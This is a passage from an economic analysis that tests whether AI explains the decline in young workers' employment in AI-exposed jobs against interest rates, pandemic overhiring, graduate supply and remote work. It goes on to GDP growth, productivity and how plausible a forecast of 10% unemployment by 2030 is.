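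| Cause | When hiring should weaken | Who should suffer most | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | From March 2022, easing after rates fall | Anyone looking for work, so mainly the young | Industries that depend on borrowing, such as construction |
| Reversal of pandemic hiring | From 2022 until staffing is back to normal | Applicants and recent hires | Technology and other firms that grew fast in 2021 |
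| More graduates | Gradually, over decades | New graduates | Jobs that require a degree |
| Remote work and outsourcing | From 2020 | Beginners, who learn from colleagues nearby | Jobs that people can do from home |
| AI | From 2023 or later, more so as tools improve | Beginners | Occupations whose tasks AI can take over, in any industry |

### Job postings since spring 2022

*Looking for the Ladder* (2026), by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, makes the case for interest rates as an explanation. It uses more than 238 million US job postings that the labor-data firm Lightcast collected between September 2019 and August 2025. Postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. The Federal Reserve began its steepest series of rate increases in four decades in March 2022. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed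 entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) makes the same point about young workers in general, whose job market began to deteriorate before ChatGPT was widely available.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also doubt that companies could have replaced junior staff with AI so quickly. In the first version of the payroll study, almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software engineering and customer service had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had begun letting other companies build ChatGPT's model into their software only that March, and it didn't sell a version with corporate security guarantees until August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses told the Census Bureau they planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

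This argument is strong for 2022 and the first half of 2023 but much weaker for later years, when companies could buy the tools they had lacked. Wang and colleagues found that changes in the mix of advertised jobs began lowering average AI exposure only after the third quarter of 2023, about when the corporate version of ChatGPT came out.

Google sells AI, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the early peak doesn't depend on Google's data. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites New York Fed researchers who found that the relative decline began before ChatGPT. The researchers also used Lightcast postings, but measured exposure differently.

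The same New York Fed researchers found that postings for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations fell at similar rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet found this too, and in their data junior postings stabilized sooner. If AI were replacing beginners, junior postings should have fallen further than senior ones. But Iscenko and Curto Millet's data end in August 2025, and by May 2026 Indeed's entry-level postings were lower than a year earlier, while its senior postings were higher. Junior and senior postings may have moved together during the general slump and diverged later.

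### Why a hiring slump shrinks the youngest group first

Iscenko and Curto Millet use aging to explain why employment would fall only among the young if postings fell equally for junior and senior staff. They imagine an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, which stops hiring for a year and lays nobody off. Over that year, the 25-year-olds leave the 22–25 age group and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group shrinks by 25%. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them.

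Aging alone can't explain why exposed jobs fell behind less-exposed ones, because young people get older in both. Either hiring fell further in exposed jobs, or those jobs rely more on people who start at 22. The second explanation is less likely because there is a similar gap among 18–21-year-olds.

The aging argument affects one of the main replies to the critics. *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the payroll study, points out that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Suppose an occupation hires 100 people a year at age 22 and nobody leaves before 26, so it has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. The table shows how far the group falls below 400 if the occupation cuts hiring to 80 a year in spring 2022.

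| Spring of | If the cut lasts one year | If the cut is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5% | 5% |
| 2024 | 5% | 10% |
| 2025 | 5% | 15% |
| 2026 | 5% | 20% |
| 2027 | 0% | 20% |

A single lasting cut in hiring in 2022 can explain a gap that was still growing in 2026, even if hiring fell no further, but a brief slump can't. Real occupations would adjust faster than this example, because employers also hire people at 24 and 25 and some young workers quit. Still, because hiring across the economy has stayed low, the widening gap is weaker evidence that AI is the cause than it seems.

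However, a temporary cause would not explain a lasting cut in hiring. Interest rates have come down from their peak, so if they were the main problem, hiring in exposed jobs should have begun to recover. Data from the next few years should give a better test of whether a one-time drop in hiring in 2022 caused the gap. If it did, the gap should stop growing among 22–25-year-olds and move to people in their late twenties.

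### Unemployment claims and graduates' first jobs

Frank and his co-authors also looked for the start of the decline in monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025, which list people still claiming benefits by state and by 22 broad occupational groups. They divided the number of claimants by the number of workers to get what they call unemployment risk. Unlike new claims, continuing claims also rise when people take longer to find a job.

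By their estimate, unemployment risk is usually 20 to 80% lower in highly exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. This gap grew during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home, then began to shrink sharply in early 2022. In some quarters from 2023 to 2025, it disappeared. In the most exposed occupations, unemployment risk rose from early 2022 and then leveled off after ChatGPT's release, even though AI kept improving and spreading.

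To compare explanations, the researchers estimated a model that includes two terms, in simplified form:

log(unemployment risk) = … + *b* × exposure × interest rate + *c* × exposure × after ChatGPT

If *b* is positive, higher interest rates raise risk more in exposed occupations. If *c* is positive, risk in those occupations rose after ChatGPT's release by more than interest rates would explain. Frank and colleagues found a large and highly significant effect after ChatGPT's release when they left out the interest-rate term. That effect was no longer significant when they included the term, though the interest-rate effect was.

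This shows that a study comparing only the periods before and after November 2022 can easily attribute the effect of interest rates to AI, but it doesn't show that interest rates were the cause. Rates were near zero until March 2022 and high for most of the time after ChatGPT's release, so a model can't separate the two effects well. Other changes in 2022 would also look like an effect of interest rates.

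Unemployment risk had fallen to a low for every exposure group by early 2022, after the pandemic spike, so part of the later rise was a return to normal. After ChatGPT's release, risk in exposed occupations was about the same as before the pandemic. But in a few states, including California and Washington, risk for computer and mathematical occupations rose after the release, and the researchers accept that timing alone can't rule out AI there.

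Most new graduates can't claim benefits, so the team also studied about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They measured how often each graduating class started jobs in the most exposed tenth of occupations, relative to its share of all new first jobs. The trend was nearly identical for the classes of 2013 to 2020. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did significantly worse on this measure, and the gap was already visible before ChatGPT's release. But these graduates were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, so the problem wasn't specific to AI-exposed work.

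Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who took exposed jobs seemed at first to have searched longer than their classmates, the reverse of earlier years. This reversal appeared because the data followed recent classes for less time. When the researchers counted only jobs that started within 12 months of graduation, the 2023 graduates in exposed jobs had again found work faster than their classmates.

Pay data offer some support for the AI explanation. Before ChatGPT's release, graduates earned more if their first job was more exposed to AI, and afterward this premium was about 70% smaller. However, the salaries are estimates from a model by the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs, and the payroll study found no clear relationship between exposure and starting pay. Graduates whose courses had covered more AI-exposed skills also found jobs slightly faster after the release, which would be hard to explain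 if AI had made those skills worthless.

### Similar declines in earlier recessions

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared the recent decline with earlier downturns. They used the household survey and the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, the government records in which Tucker found falling employment among young people in exposed industries. Their measure is a triple difference:

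(young exposed − young less exposed) − (older exposed − older less exposed)

The triple difference compares changes in employment. Suppose employment of young people falls by 8% in exposed jobs and rises by 4% in less-exposed ones, a difference of −12 points. Among older workers, it rises by 5% in exposed jobs and 3% in less-exposed ones, a difference of +2 points. Subtracting the older workers' difference from the young workers' gives a triple difference of −14 points and removes effects on exposed jobs that are common to all ages.

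In their recent estimates, employment of young people in exposed jobs was lower than expected from the other three groups, by about 16% in the government records and 12% in the household survey (−0.178 and −0.127 on a logarithmic scale). The first estimate remained negative under a different statistical method, while the second became much smaller and imprecise.

Meng and Chen found similar relative declines among young people in the same kinds of jobs during and after earlier recessions, before generative AI existed. The size of the recent decline is therefore not good evidence that AI caused it.

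But the United States hasn't had a recession since ChatGPT's release. A decline normally seen in recessions has happened while total employment was growing. One possible explanation is the low-hire, low-fire job market, which closes off entry-level jobs much as a recession does. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management was still making that argument in June 2026, according to Fortune. The argument doesn't rule out AI, which could be one reason employers hire so little.

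### Are AI-exposed jobs sensitive to interest rates?

Iscenko and Curto Millet consider information, finance and insurance, and professional and technical services to be among the industries most sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. They found that these industries employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. Still, most workers in the most exposed fifth are in other industries.

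They also note that postings fell more for exposed occupations than for others in early 2020, when generative AI couldn't have been the reason. Employment, however, fell more in the less-exposed occupations, because lockdowns destroyed more jobs there. A sharp fall in postings is therefore not a reliable sign that employment will fall by as much.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that the most AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends on borrowing, but AI can do little of the work. If rates explained the gap, employment of young people should have weakened in construction rather than in accounting.

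Both sides cite a 2020 paper by Gregor Zens, Maximilian Böck and Thomas Zörner on how changes in interest rates affect different workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet conclude from it that workers whose tasks are easily automated suffer more when rates rise. Brynjolfsson's team obtained the paper's estimates for each occupation and compared them with AI exposure. This comparison is more direct because "easily automated" in 2020 didn't mean the tasks that language models can do.

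When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates in their payroll study, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations among 22–25-year-olds narrowed only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. This suggests that interest rates explain little of the gap, but the sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect how rates affect industries that make goods. They may miss how rates affected software companies and consultancies in 2022. The researchers also acknowledge that the estimates aren't broken down by age.

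*You're (not) Hired*, Tucker's Census Bureau paper, separately tests industries and finds that employment and hiring in highly exposed ones didn't react unusually strongly to unexpected changes in interest rates. Tucker's upper estimate is that monetary policy caused a quarter of young workers' relative decline, based on rate changes through 2023 and employment through mid-2025. This is probably the best available guide to the size of the effect. By that estimate, interest rates are a real but secondary cause of the gap, although they may explain more of the general slowdown in hiring.

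### The reversal of pandemic hiring

Leaving out technology firms hardly reduces the gap in the payroll study, and leaving out computer occupations makes essentially no difference. If companies were only correcting for hiring too many people during the pandemic, the decline should be concentrated in technology and end once staffing returned to normal. Postings for software developers did peak in early 2022 and then fall sharply.

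The study also compared the most and least exposed occupations at firms with records since 2018. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. They had lost that gain by November 2022, and they then fell roughly 17 points further.

The end of a pandemic distortion seems to account for the first 13 points but not the next 17, so overhiring is a poor explanation for most of the gap since ChatGPT, unless employers cut back much too far. It better explains the fall in total white-collar employment, which peaked well above some versions of its long-term trend.

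Overhiring in offices also explains little of the 2020 peak. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found that young people in less-exposed occupations lost far more jobs during the pandemic than those in more-exposed ones. As those jobs came back, exposed occupations seemed to be falling behind even where they weren't shrinking.

Suppose both groups start with 100 young workers, and the pandemic cuts the less-exposed group to 80 and the exposed group to 95. Both later return to 100. Measured from the low point, the less-exposed group has grown by 25% and the exposed group by about 5%. A study starting at that point would find a gap of about 20 points, although both groups are the same size as before the pandemic.

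Dominski and Lee, whose data run to mid-2026, found no evidence that exposed occupations were already losing young workers before generative AI. When they measured changes from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the decline was about half the size of their main estimate but still statistically significant. Their findings conflict with Frank and his co-authors' account, though the two teams measured different things. Employers can advertise fewer jobs, and graduates can start fewer, for some time before the number of young employees falls.

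Starting in 2022, Section 174 of the tax code also required companies to deduct the cost of domestic research, including software developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once. A startup with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in developers' salaries made no profit, but could deduct at most a fifth of the salaries in the first year, so it owed tax on at least $800,000. This gave software companies a reason to hire fewer developers. That explanation can't account for the fall in the number of young receptionists or accountants, and Frank and his co-authors offer it only as a hypothesis.

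### The growing supply of graduates

Money reports that nearly 40% of the workforce now has at least a bachelor's degree, up from about a quarter in the early 2000s. Only 22% of jobs required one in 2021. More graduates competing for a limited number of suitable jobs would help explain why their unemployment advantage was already disappearing in 2019.

However, the change is slow, at well under one percentage point a year, and wouldn't produce a sudden break in 2022 or 2023. Also, if more people want to be accountants and employers' needs don't change, pay should fall and employers should hire at least as many as before. The payroll study instead found fewer young people in exposed jobs and little difference in pay. A larger supply can explain why more graduates are unemployed or working in cafés, but not why fewer young people work in accounting.

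A more serious possibility is that graduates know less because lockdowns disrupted their schooling. This would affect young people but not their older colleagues, and it could get worse as more of those students graduated. The Dallas Fed economists also name education as a possible cause of the decline other than AI. Weaker schooling would help explain why the payroll study's gap halves after controls for education, but not why the number of young workers also fell in exposed jobs that rarely require a degree.

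### Remote work and outsourcing

Remote work could hurt beginners because they learn by watching colleagues and asking them questions. If training a 22-year-old over video calls takes longer, employers may prefer someone who already knows the job. Companies may also realize that work done from an employee's home could be done more cheaply in another country. If either explanation is right, young people should fare worse in all jobs that can be done remotely, whether or not AI can do them.

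The payroll study tested this in three ways. Adjusting for how often job postings in each occupation offer remote work reduced the 18-point gap to about 15 points. Adjusting for whether people can do the job from home at all reduced it to about 17. Young workers' employment also grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations when the study separated jobs that people can do from home from those they can't, and this was true in both groups.

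The economists Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found instead that remote work explained much of the relationship between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* followed their method as closely as payroll data allowed and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job postings, and identified junior staff by role instead of age. A 35-year-old who changes careers is junior by role but not by age, so the two teams may have measured different groups.

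The effects of AI and remote work are also hard to separate because so many AI-exposed jobs are office jobs that people can do from home. Only two occupations in the least exposed fifth can be done from home. Companies that adopted remote work were also more likely to adopt generative AI later, so part of AI's effect could be mistaken for an effect of remote work.

The evidence against outsourcing as an explanation is weaker. The payroll study relies on its result for jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks. But companies have sent bookkeeping abroad for decades, even though it is officially classified as work that can't be done from home. A proper test would check whether the employers that stopped hiring young Americans hired people overseas instead.

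### Jobs where AI takes over tasks

The best reply to the critics is that young workers lost ground in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, but not in those where people mostly use it for help. Higher interest rates, remote work or pandemic schooling wouldn't obviously produce that difference. SIEPR's report on employers is also consistent with an AI effect. It says human resources executives see AI's impact more in merging roles and avoiding new hires, where AI can automate many of the tasks.

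Even this evidence has another explanation. Tasks that people can hand to Claude usually have clear instructions and results that are easy to check, which also makes them easy to send to contractors abroad or to cut when money is short. Controlling for remote work doesn't remove this problem.

The payroll study also adjusted for interest-rate sensitivity, education and remote work together. This reduced the gap among 22–25-year-olds from 18 points to 8, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Education accounted for most of the reduction.

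Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably explain much of the weakness in 2022 and 2023. They explain the continued decline since 2024 less well, and that is the period in which Brynjolfsson's team found a clear effect with their broadest controls. Education is the alternative explanation that is hardest to dismiss. None of the replies shows how much of the remaining gap is due to AI and how much to something else that affects the same young graduates.

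### Comparing employers that adopt AI with those that don't

All of these studies infer AI's effect from the kind of work people do. A more direct test is whether employers that use AI hire fewer beginners than similar employers that don't. Interest rates and the supply of graduates affect both groups, so this comparison could remove much of the confusion between their effects and AI's. Brynjolfsson's team can't make it with their current payroll data because the firms are anonymous and they can't find out which ones use AI.

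Studies of firms that adopted AI disagree about its effect on jobs. Frank and his co-authors describe one that compared firms advertising generative AI jobs with firms that didn't. It found that junior employment fell at the adopters from 2023. Frank and his co-authors object that, in the study's overall figures, junior employment had already begun to fall behind senior employment in mid-2022. The Ramp and Revelio Labs study found that entry-level employment grew at the companies that invested most in AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no change in job creation or destruction at Danish workplaces that adopted AI.

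The main problem with comparing companies that adopt AI with those that don't is that employers don't adopt it at random. Suppose two software companies each have 100 junior employees. One hired too many people in 2021 and buys AI tools as part of its cost-cutting. It shrinks to 85 juniors, as it would have without AI, while the other keeps all 100. Comparing the two would wrongly attribute all 15 lost jobs to AI. The opposite error occurs when a booming company adopts AI and its growth is attributed to the technology, which may have happened in the Ramp study. Researchers can match companies on size, industry and past growth, but they can't see what managers were already planning.

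AI can also affect employers that don't adopt it. If an accounting firm uses AI to cut its prices and takes clients from a rival, it may hire five more juniors while the rival loses ten. In a comparison of adopters with non-adopters, AI adoption would be associated with 15 more junior jobs, although the two firms together have five fewer. If the rival instead stops hiring because it expects to buy AI next year, junior employment may fall equally at both firms, and the comparison would show no effect.

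It is also difficult to decide which companies count as AI adopters. A company that advertises for AI specialists may be building a product to sell, while one whose staff use ChatGPT all day may never mention AI in a job posting. Records of actual use, linked to each employer's hiring, would solve this problem. Researchers could also rule out most other differences between adopters and non-adopters if a large company introduced the same tools in some offices a year before others, for reasons unrelated to how those offices were doing. They would still miss the jobs lost at the company's competitors.

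## Growth, productivity and the time left for the forecast

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, not far below the 5 to 10% growth in the Davos warning. The government had first estimated 3.4% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). An annual rate is how much output would grow if it kept up the quarter's pace for a year. Adjusted for inflation, output actually rose 1.1% from the previous quarter (IANS, 2026, *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc*).

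Growth was weaker in the first half of the year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put it at 2.1% in the first quarter and 1.5% in the second. The bureau's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows the second-quarter figure revised up to 2.2%. Over the three quarters, growth averaged an annual rate of about 2.9%. *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), by the economist James Hamilton on Econbrowser, gives the average since 1947 as 3.1%. Output would have to grow at an annual rate of about 12% in the fourth quarter to be 5% higher than a year earlier.

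One third-quarter figure does fall within Amodei's range, the 5.8% growth rate of consumer spending and private fixed investment combined. But this figure measures what Americans bought, including imports, while GDP measures what the country produced.

Much of the revision from 3.4% to 4.3% came from software, mainly because the bureau received new data on prices. If companies spend 10% more on software and prices rise by 5%, they get about 5% more software, but if prices did not rise, they get 10% more. Growth estimates depend heavily on how well statisticians measure software prices, and those measurements will matter more if AI makes software much cheaper to write.

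### How much growth came from building AI

Companies spent heavily on AI equipment in 2026. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reported that investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter. But much of that equipment comes from abroad. When a company imports $1 million of servers, investment rises by $1 million, statisticians subtract $1 million for imports, and GDP stays the same.

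*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) estimates how much the AI buildout adds to US GDP growth after subtracting imports. The three Federal Reserve Board economists added up the growth contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjusted for trade in computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their results. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI buildout added 0.73 percentage points to growth of 2.1%, or about a third of the total. In the last quarter of 2025, it added 0.75 points before subtracting imports and only 0.14 points after.

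These estimates probably overstate AI's contribution, because they include ordinary office computers and software unrelated to AI. The choice of categories matters less than the treatment of imports. Knightley, an economist at ING, calculated that technology investment, without subtracting imports, made up 50% of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 by a broad definition and 44% by a narrower one.

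Economist Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) compares third-quarter investment in computers and software with imports of computers and semiconductors. The two were about equal, so they roughly canceled out. The comparison leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which employs Americans. It may also miss imported chips still in warehouses at the end of the quarter, since those count as inventories.

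The accounting can't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) argues that data centers are taking construction workers and chips away from other projects, and notes that investment in other structures has been falling since the start of 2025. Such displacement would make AI's true contribution smaller. But he also attributes much of the growth in consumer spending to rising share prices, which he links to AI, and that would make the contribution larger.

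All of this growth comes from building AI systems. A data center adds to GDP while it is being built, even if nobody ever uses it. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, also distinguish the investment boom, which is already in the GDP figures, from AI's effect on productivity, which economists still dispute. The Davos warning depends on the productivity effect, because AI has to do people's work before it can both raise output and leave them without jobs.

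### Productivity in 2026

Labor productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by 2.1% in nonfarm businesses in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth at 2.2% in the year to the second quarter. The third-quarter figure predates the GDP revision, which will probably raise it to 2.3 or 2.4%.

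Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that from July to September, output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% and hours worked at 0.1%, so productivity grew at 3.6%. Businesses produced more with almost no extra hours, as they would in Amodei's scenario, but unemployment didn't rise. A single quarter is also a poor guide. The first estimate of productivity growth for the same quarter of 2025 was higher, at 4.9%.

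Since late 2019, productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. Growth over the last year was no faster than the 2.2% average, which includes three years before ChatGPT's release. If AI were already transforming office work, productivity should also grow faster in information, finance and professional services than in other industries. Soto and colleagues found that it does, but that the trends in industries more and less exposed to AI have been fairly consistent over time.

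Labor's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Amodei expects something like this, with output rising and a smaller share of it going to workers. But labor's share would also fall if prices rose faster than wages or if chip companies' profits surged.

Official figures may miss some of AI's benefits. If a translation agency halves its prices and translates twice as much, its revenue doesn't change, and statisticians who overlook the price cut will record no growth. But uncounted output would lower measured GDP as well as measured productivity, so it can't explain how GDP growth could reach 5% while productivity growth stayed near 2%.

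### What 10% unemployment with fast growth requires

Assume that the labor force and the hours each person works stay the same. At 4% unemployment, 96 of every 100 people in the labor force have jobs. At 10%, 90 do. Employment is then 6.25% lower, since 90 / 96 = 0.9375. If output grows at a yearly rate *g* while unemployment takes *n* years to make that climb, output per worker must grow each year by

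(1 + *g*) / 0.9375^(1/*n*) − 1

The table shows the result for the two ends of Amodei's growth range.

| Time for unemployment to go from 4% to 10% | With 5% GDP growth | With 10% GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 12.0% | 17.3% |
| Three and a half years (to May 2030) | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Five years | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| Already steady at 10% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

Even the five-year case with 5% growth requires productivity to rise three times as fast as it did in the year to the third quarter of 2026. A growing labor force would slightly lower the required productivity growth, because more people would be working at any given unemployment rate. People giving up on work would raise it. If half of those who lost their jobs stopped looking, employment would have to fall by about 11% before unemployment reached 10%. If that happened in a year of 5% growth, output per worker would have to rise by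 about 18%.

The same calculation can be done with the country's actual growth in output per worker, 2.1% a year. If that rate continued and unemployment rose to 10% over five years, GDP would grow by only 0.8% a year. If unemployment reached 10% in one year, GDP would fall by more than 4%. Without much faster productivity growth, 10% unemployment would come with a slump. Productivity is therefore at least as important as unemployment for spotting early signs that the Davos warning is coming true.

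### Why job losses might come long after AI can do the work

AI's abilities are improving much faster than productivity. The evaluation group METR measures the longest tasks that a model can complete on half of its attempts, based on how long they take a skilled person. In July, Soto and colleagues wrote that within years models could complete tasks that take a full working week. In November, METR reported that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, mostly in software, and that this figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would pass 40 hours in about two more months.

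An employer can't leave a system unsupervised if it fails half the time. Employers also have to pay to fit AI into their own systems, a fixed cost that Soto and colleagues separate from the cost of running it. An insurer, for example, may have to connect a model to an old policy database, test it for mistakes and decide who is responsible for them. If that cost $2 million, the insurer would need more than eight years to recover the money by replacing four clerks who each cost $60,000 a year, but only ten months by replacing 40. A fall in the fixed cost could therefore make AI worthwhile for many smaller employers within a short time.

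Not all running costs are falling, either. Chips now provide much more computing per dollar, but memory is scarce, and Baker reports that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter.

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey publishes the share of firms that have used AI in the previous two weeks. Soto and colleagues report that this share is rising and is generally higher among larger firms. They add that other surveys find shallow use even where many firms have adopted AI. The Census figure doesn't measure how much a firm uses AI, so a firm where one person asked a chatbot for a slogan counts the same as one that has rebuilt its billing department around AI.

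Counting firms can also misrepresent how many workers AI reaches. If 10 firms with 500 employees each use AI and 90 firms with five employees each don't, adoption is 10%, but the adopters employ 92% of the workers. Surveys of people avoid this problem. Rubinton and Patro put the share of US workers using generative AI at 37% in August 2025. Such wide use with so little visible effect on productivity suggests that most of these workers were using it for small parts of their jobs.

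Speeding up one part of a job does little if another part is still slow. A programmer who writes code 10% faster doesn't deliver products 10% faster if each change waits a week for a security review. When AI makes work cheaper, customers may also buy more of it, as in the Jevons argument about lawyers.

These two effects can hide AI's impact for a long time and then stop hiding it. In the invented example below, a city has 100 lawyers, AI takes over a growing share of their work, and prices fall.

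| Share of the work AI does | Output per lawyer | Legal work clients buy | Lawyers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 | 150 |
| 80% | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| 98% | 50 | 6 | 12 |

Employment rises by half, returns to its starting level and then collapses, while AI improves throughout. The exact path depends on the made-up demand figures, but employment eventually collapses whatever the figures, as long as demand for legal work has some limit and AI keeps taking over the remaining work. If AI stops at 80% of the work, the lawyers keep their jobs.

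History also suggests a delay. Soto and colleagues note that productivity gains from technologies with many uses have tended to come years after the investment. Companies first have to reorganize, and much of that effort doesn't count as output. If a firm takes five of its 100 employees off their normal work to redesign its procedures, it may look 5% less productive until they finish.

### Do workers adapt until progress outruns them?

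In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei explains the delay by arguing that people adapt by moving to the tasks and jobs AI can't yet do, until it improves too quickly for them to keep up. The first part of this explanation matches the data well. Layoffs were low in 2026, employment of experienced workers had grown in AI-exposed occupations, and McCrory found that skilled people get more out of Claude. But economists who expect people to keep adapting would predict all of this too, so the evidence doesn't favor his view over theirs.

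He then argues that AI companies will find whatever models can't do and train the next ones to do it. METR's results make this believable for software. The argument is less convincing for tasks that people keep doing for reasons other than skill. Better training can't give a model a license to approve prescriptions, and some clients will want to hold a person responsible when advice goes wrong. Such barriers can fall, but the timing depends on legislators and customers.

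The weakest step in the forecast is the assumption that people who lose office jobs will find no other work. Amodei thinks AI will also have taken the similar jobs they could move to. But workers who take any other job don't count as unemployed, and he expects AI to advance more slowly in physical work. So far the rest of the economy has kept adding jobs while white-collar employment has fallen.

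Mass unemployment would require something to stop people from taking the remaining jobs. Wages might not fall far enough for employers to hire everyone. A 50-year-old accountant may be unable to do a roofer's job, or may refuse to for a year or two. If enough people lost their incomes at once, they would also spend less in restaurants and shops, which would need fewer staff. These are plausible reasons for a period of high unemployment, but the more people cut their spending, the harder it becomes to have 5% growth at the same time. Spending by companies and wealthy shareholders would have to make up the difference.

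Amodei's argument relies most on the speed of AI progress, but so far the job market hasn't changed at the same pace. As models improved, job finding among workers exposed to AI recovered somewhat, and the employment gap for young workers seems to have widened no faster than before. Perhaps employers are still catching up with what AI can do, or perhaps AI's ability matters less for jobs than Amodei thinks, and data from 2026 can't distinguish between these explanations.

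### From November 2026 to May 2030

Amodei's May 2025 forecast of 10 to 20% unemployment runs until May 2030, 42 months after November 2026. Reaching 10% from 4.0% by then would take an average rise of 0.14 percentage points a month. Unemployment rose faster in the last long recession, by about 0.23 points a month, from 5.0% in December 2007 to 10.0% in October 2009. At that pace, unemployment could stay at 4.0% until about March 2028 and still reach 10% in time. Reaching 20% by May 2030 would take an average rise of 0.38 points a month from November 2026, well above the recession's pace.

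A monthly rise of 0.14 percentage points in the unemployment rate is about 240,000 people, so a 5% drop in hiring or a 15% increase in layoffs could be enough to start such a rise if nothing else changed. Sustaining it is harder because, as the number of unemployed people grows, more of them find work each month unless their chances of finding it keep getting worse.

The comparison with 2007–2009 shows that unemployment can rise this fast, but not that high unemployment can coincide with fast growth. The US economy was in recession from December 2007 to June 2009, during most of that rise.

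Unemployment could even rise suddenly because AI earned less than investors hoped. Baker warns that the economy is vulnerable to a collapse of what he calls the AI bubble. If companies stopped building data centers and share prices fell, construction workers would lose their jobs and households would cut their spending. GDP growth would then fall as unemployment rose.

Low unemployment in November 2026 can neither refute nor support a forecast of a late, sudden rise, because that forecast also implies low unemployment before the rise begins.

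Suppose, for illustration, that in 2025 someone gave a 20% chance to a steady rise to 10% unemployment that would be visible by late 2026, a 20% chance to a late, sudden rise, and a 60% chance to no such rise. Suppose also that the chance of unemployment being 4.5% or lower in November 2026 was 10% with a steady rise and 90% in each of the other cases. The actual rate was 4.0%, so this person should cut the chance of a steady rise from 20% to about 3%, and raise the chance of a late rise from 20% to about 24% and the chance of no rise from 60% to about 73%.

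The low unemployment rate is reassuring because it has reduced the total chance of reaching 10% from 40% to 27%. A late rise has become slightly more likely, but only because a steady rise has nearly been ruled out. A late rise is still a third as likely as no rise, as it was before the November figure.

Other data could shift those odds before unemployment changes. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a lasting change in hiring or layoffs among AI-exposed workers, productivity gains that accompany AI investment, and a widening productivity gap between more- and less-exposed industries. In July they judged the evidence to fit a period of building AI rather than the start of widespread job losses.
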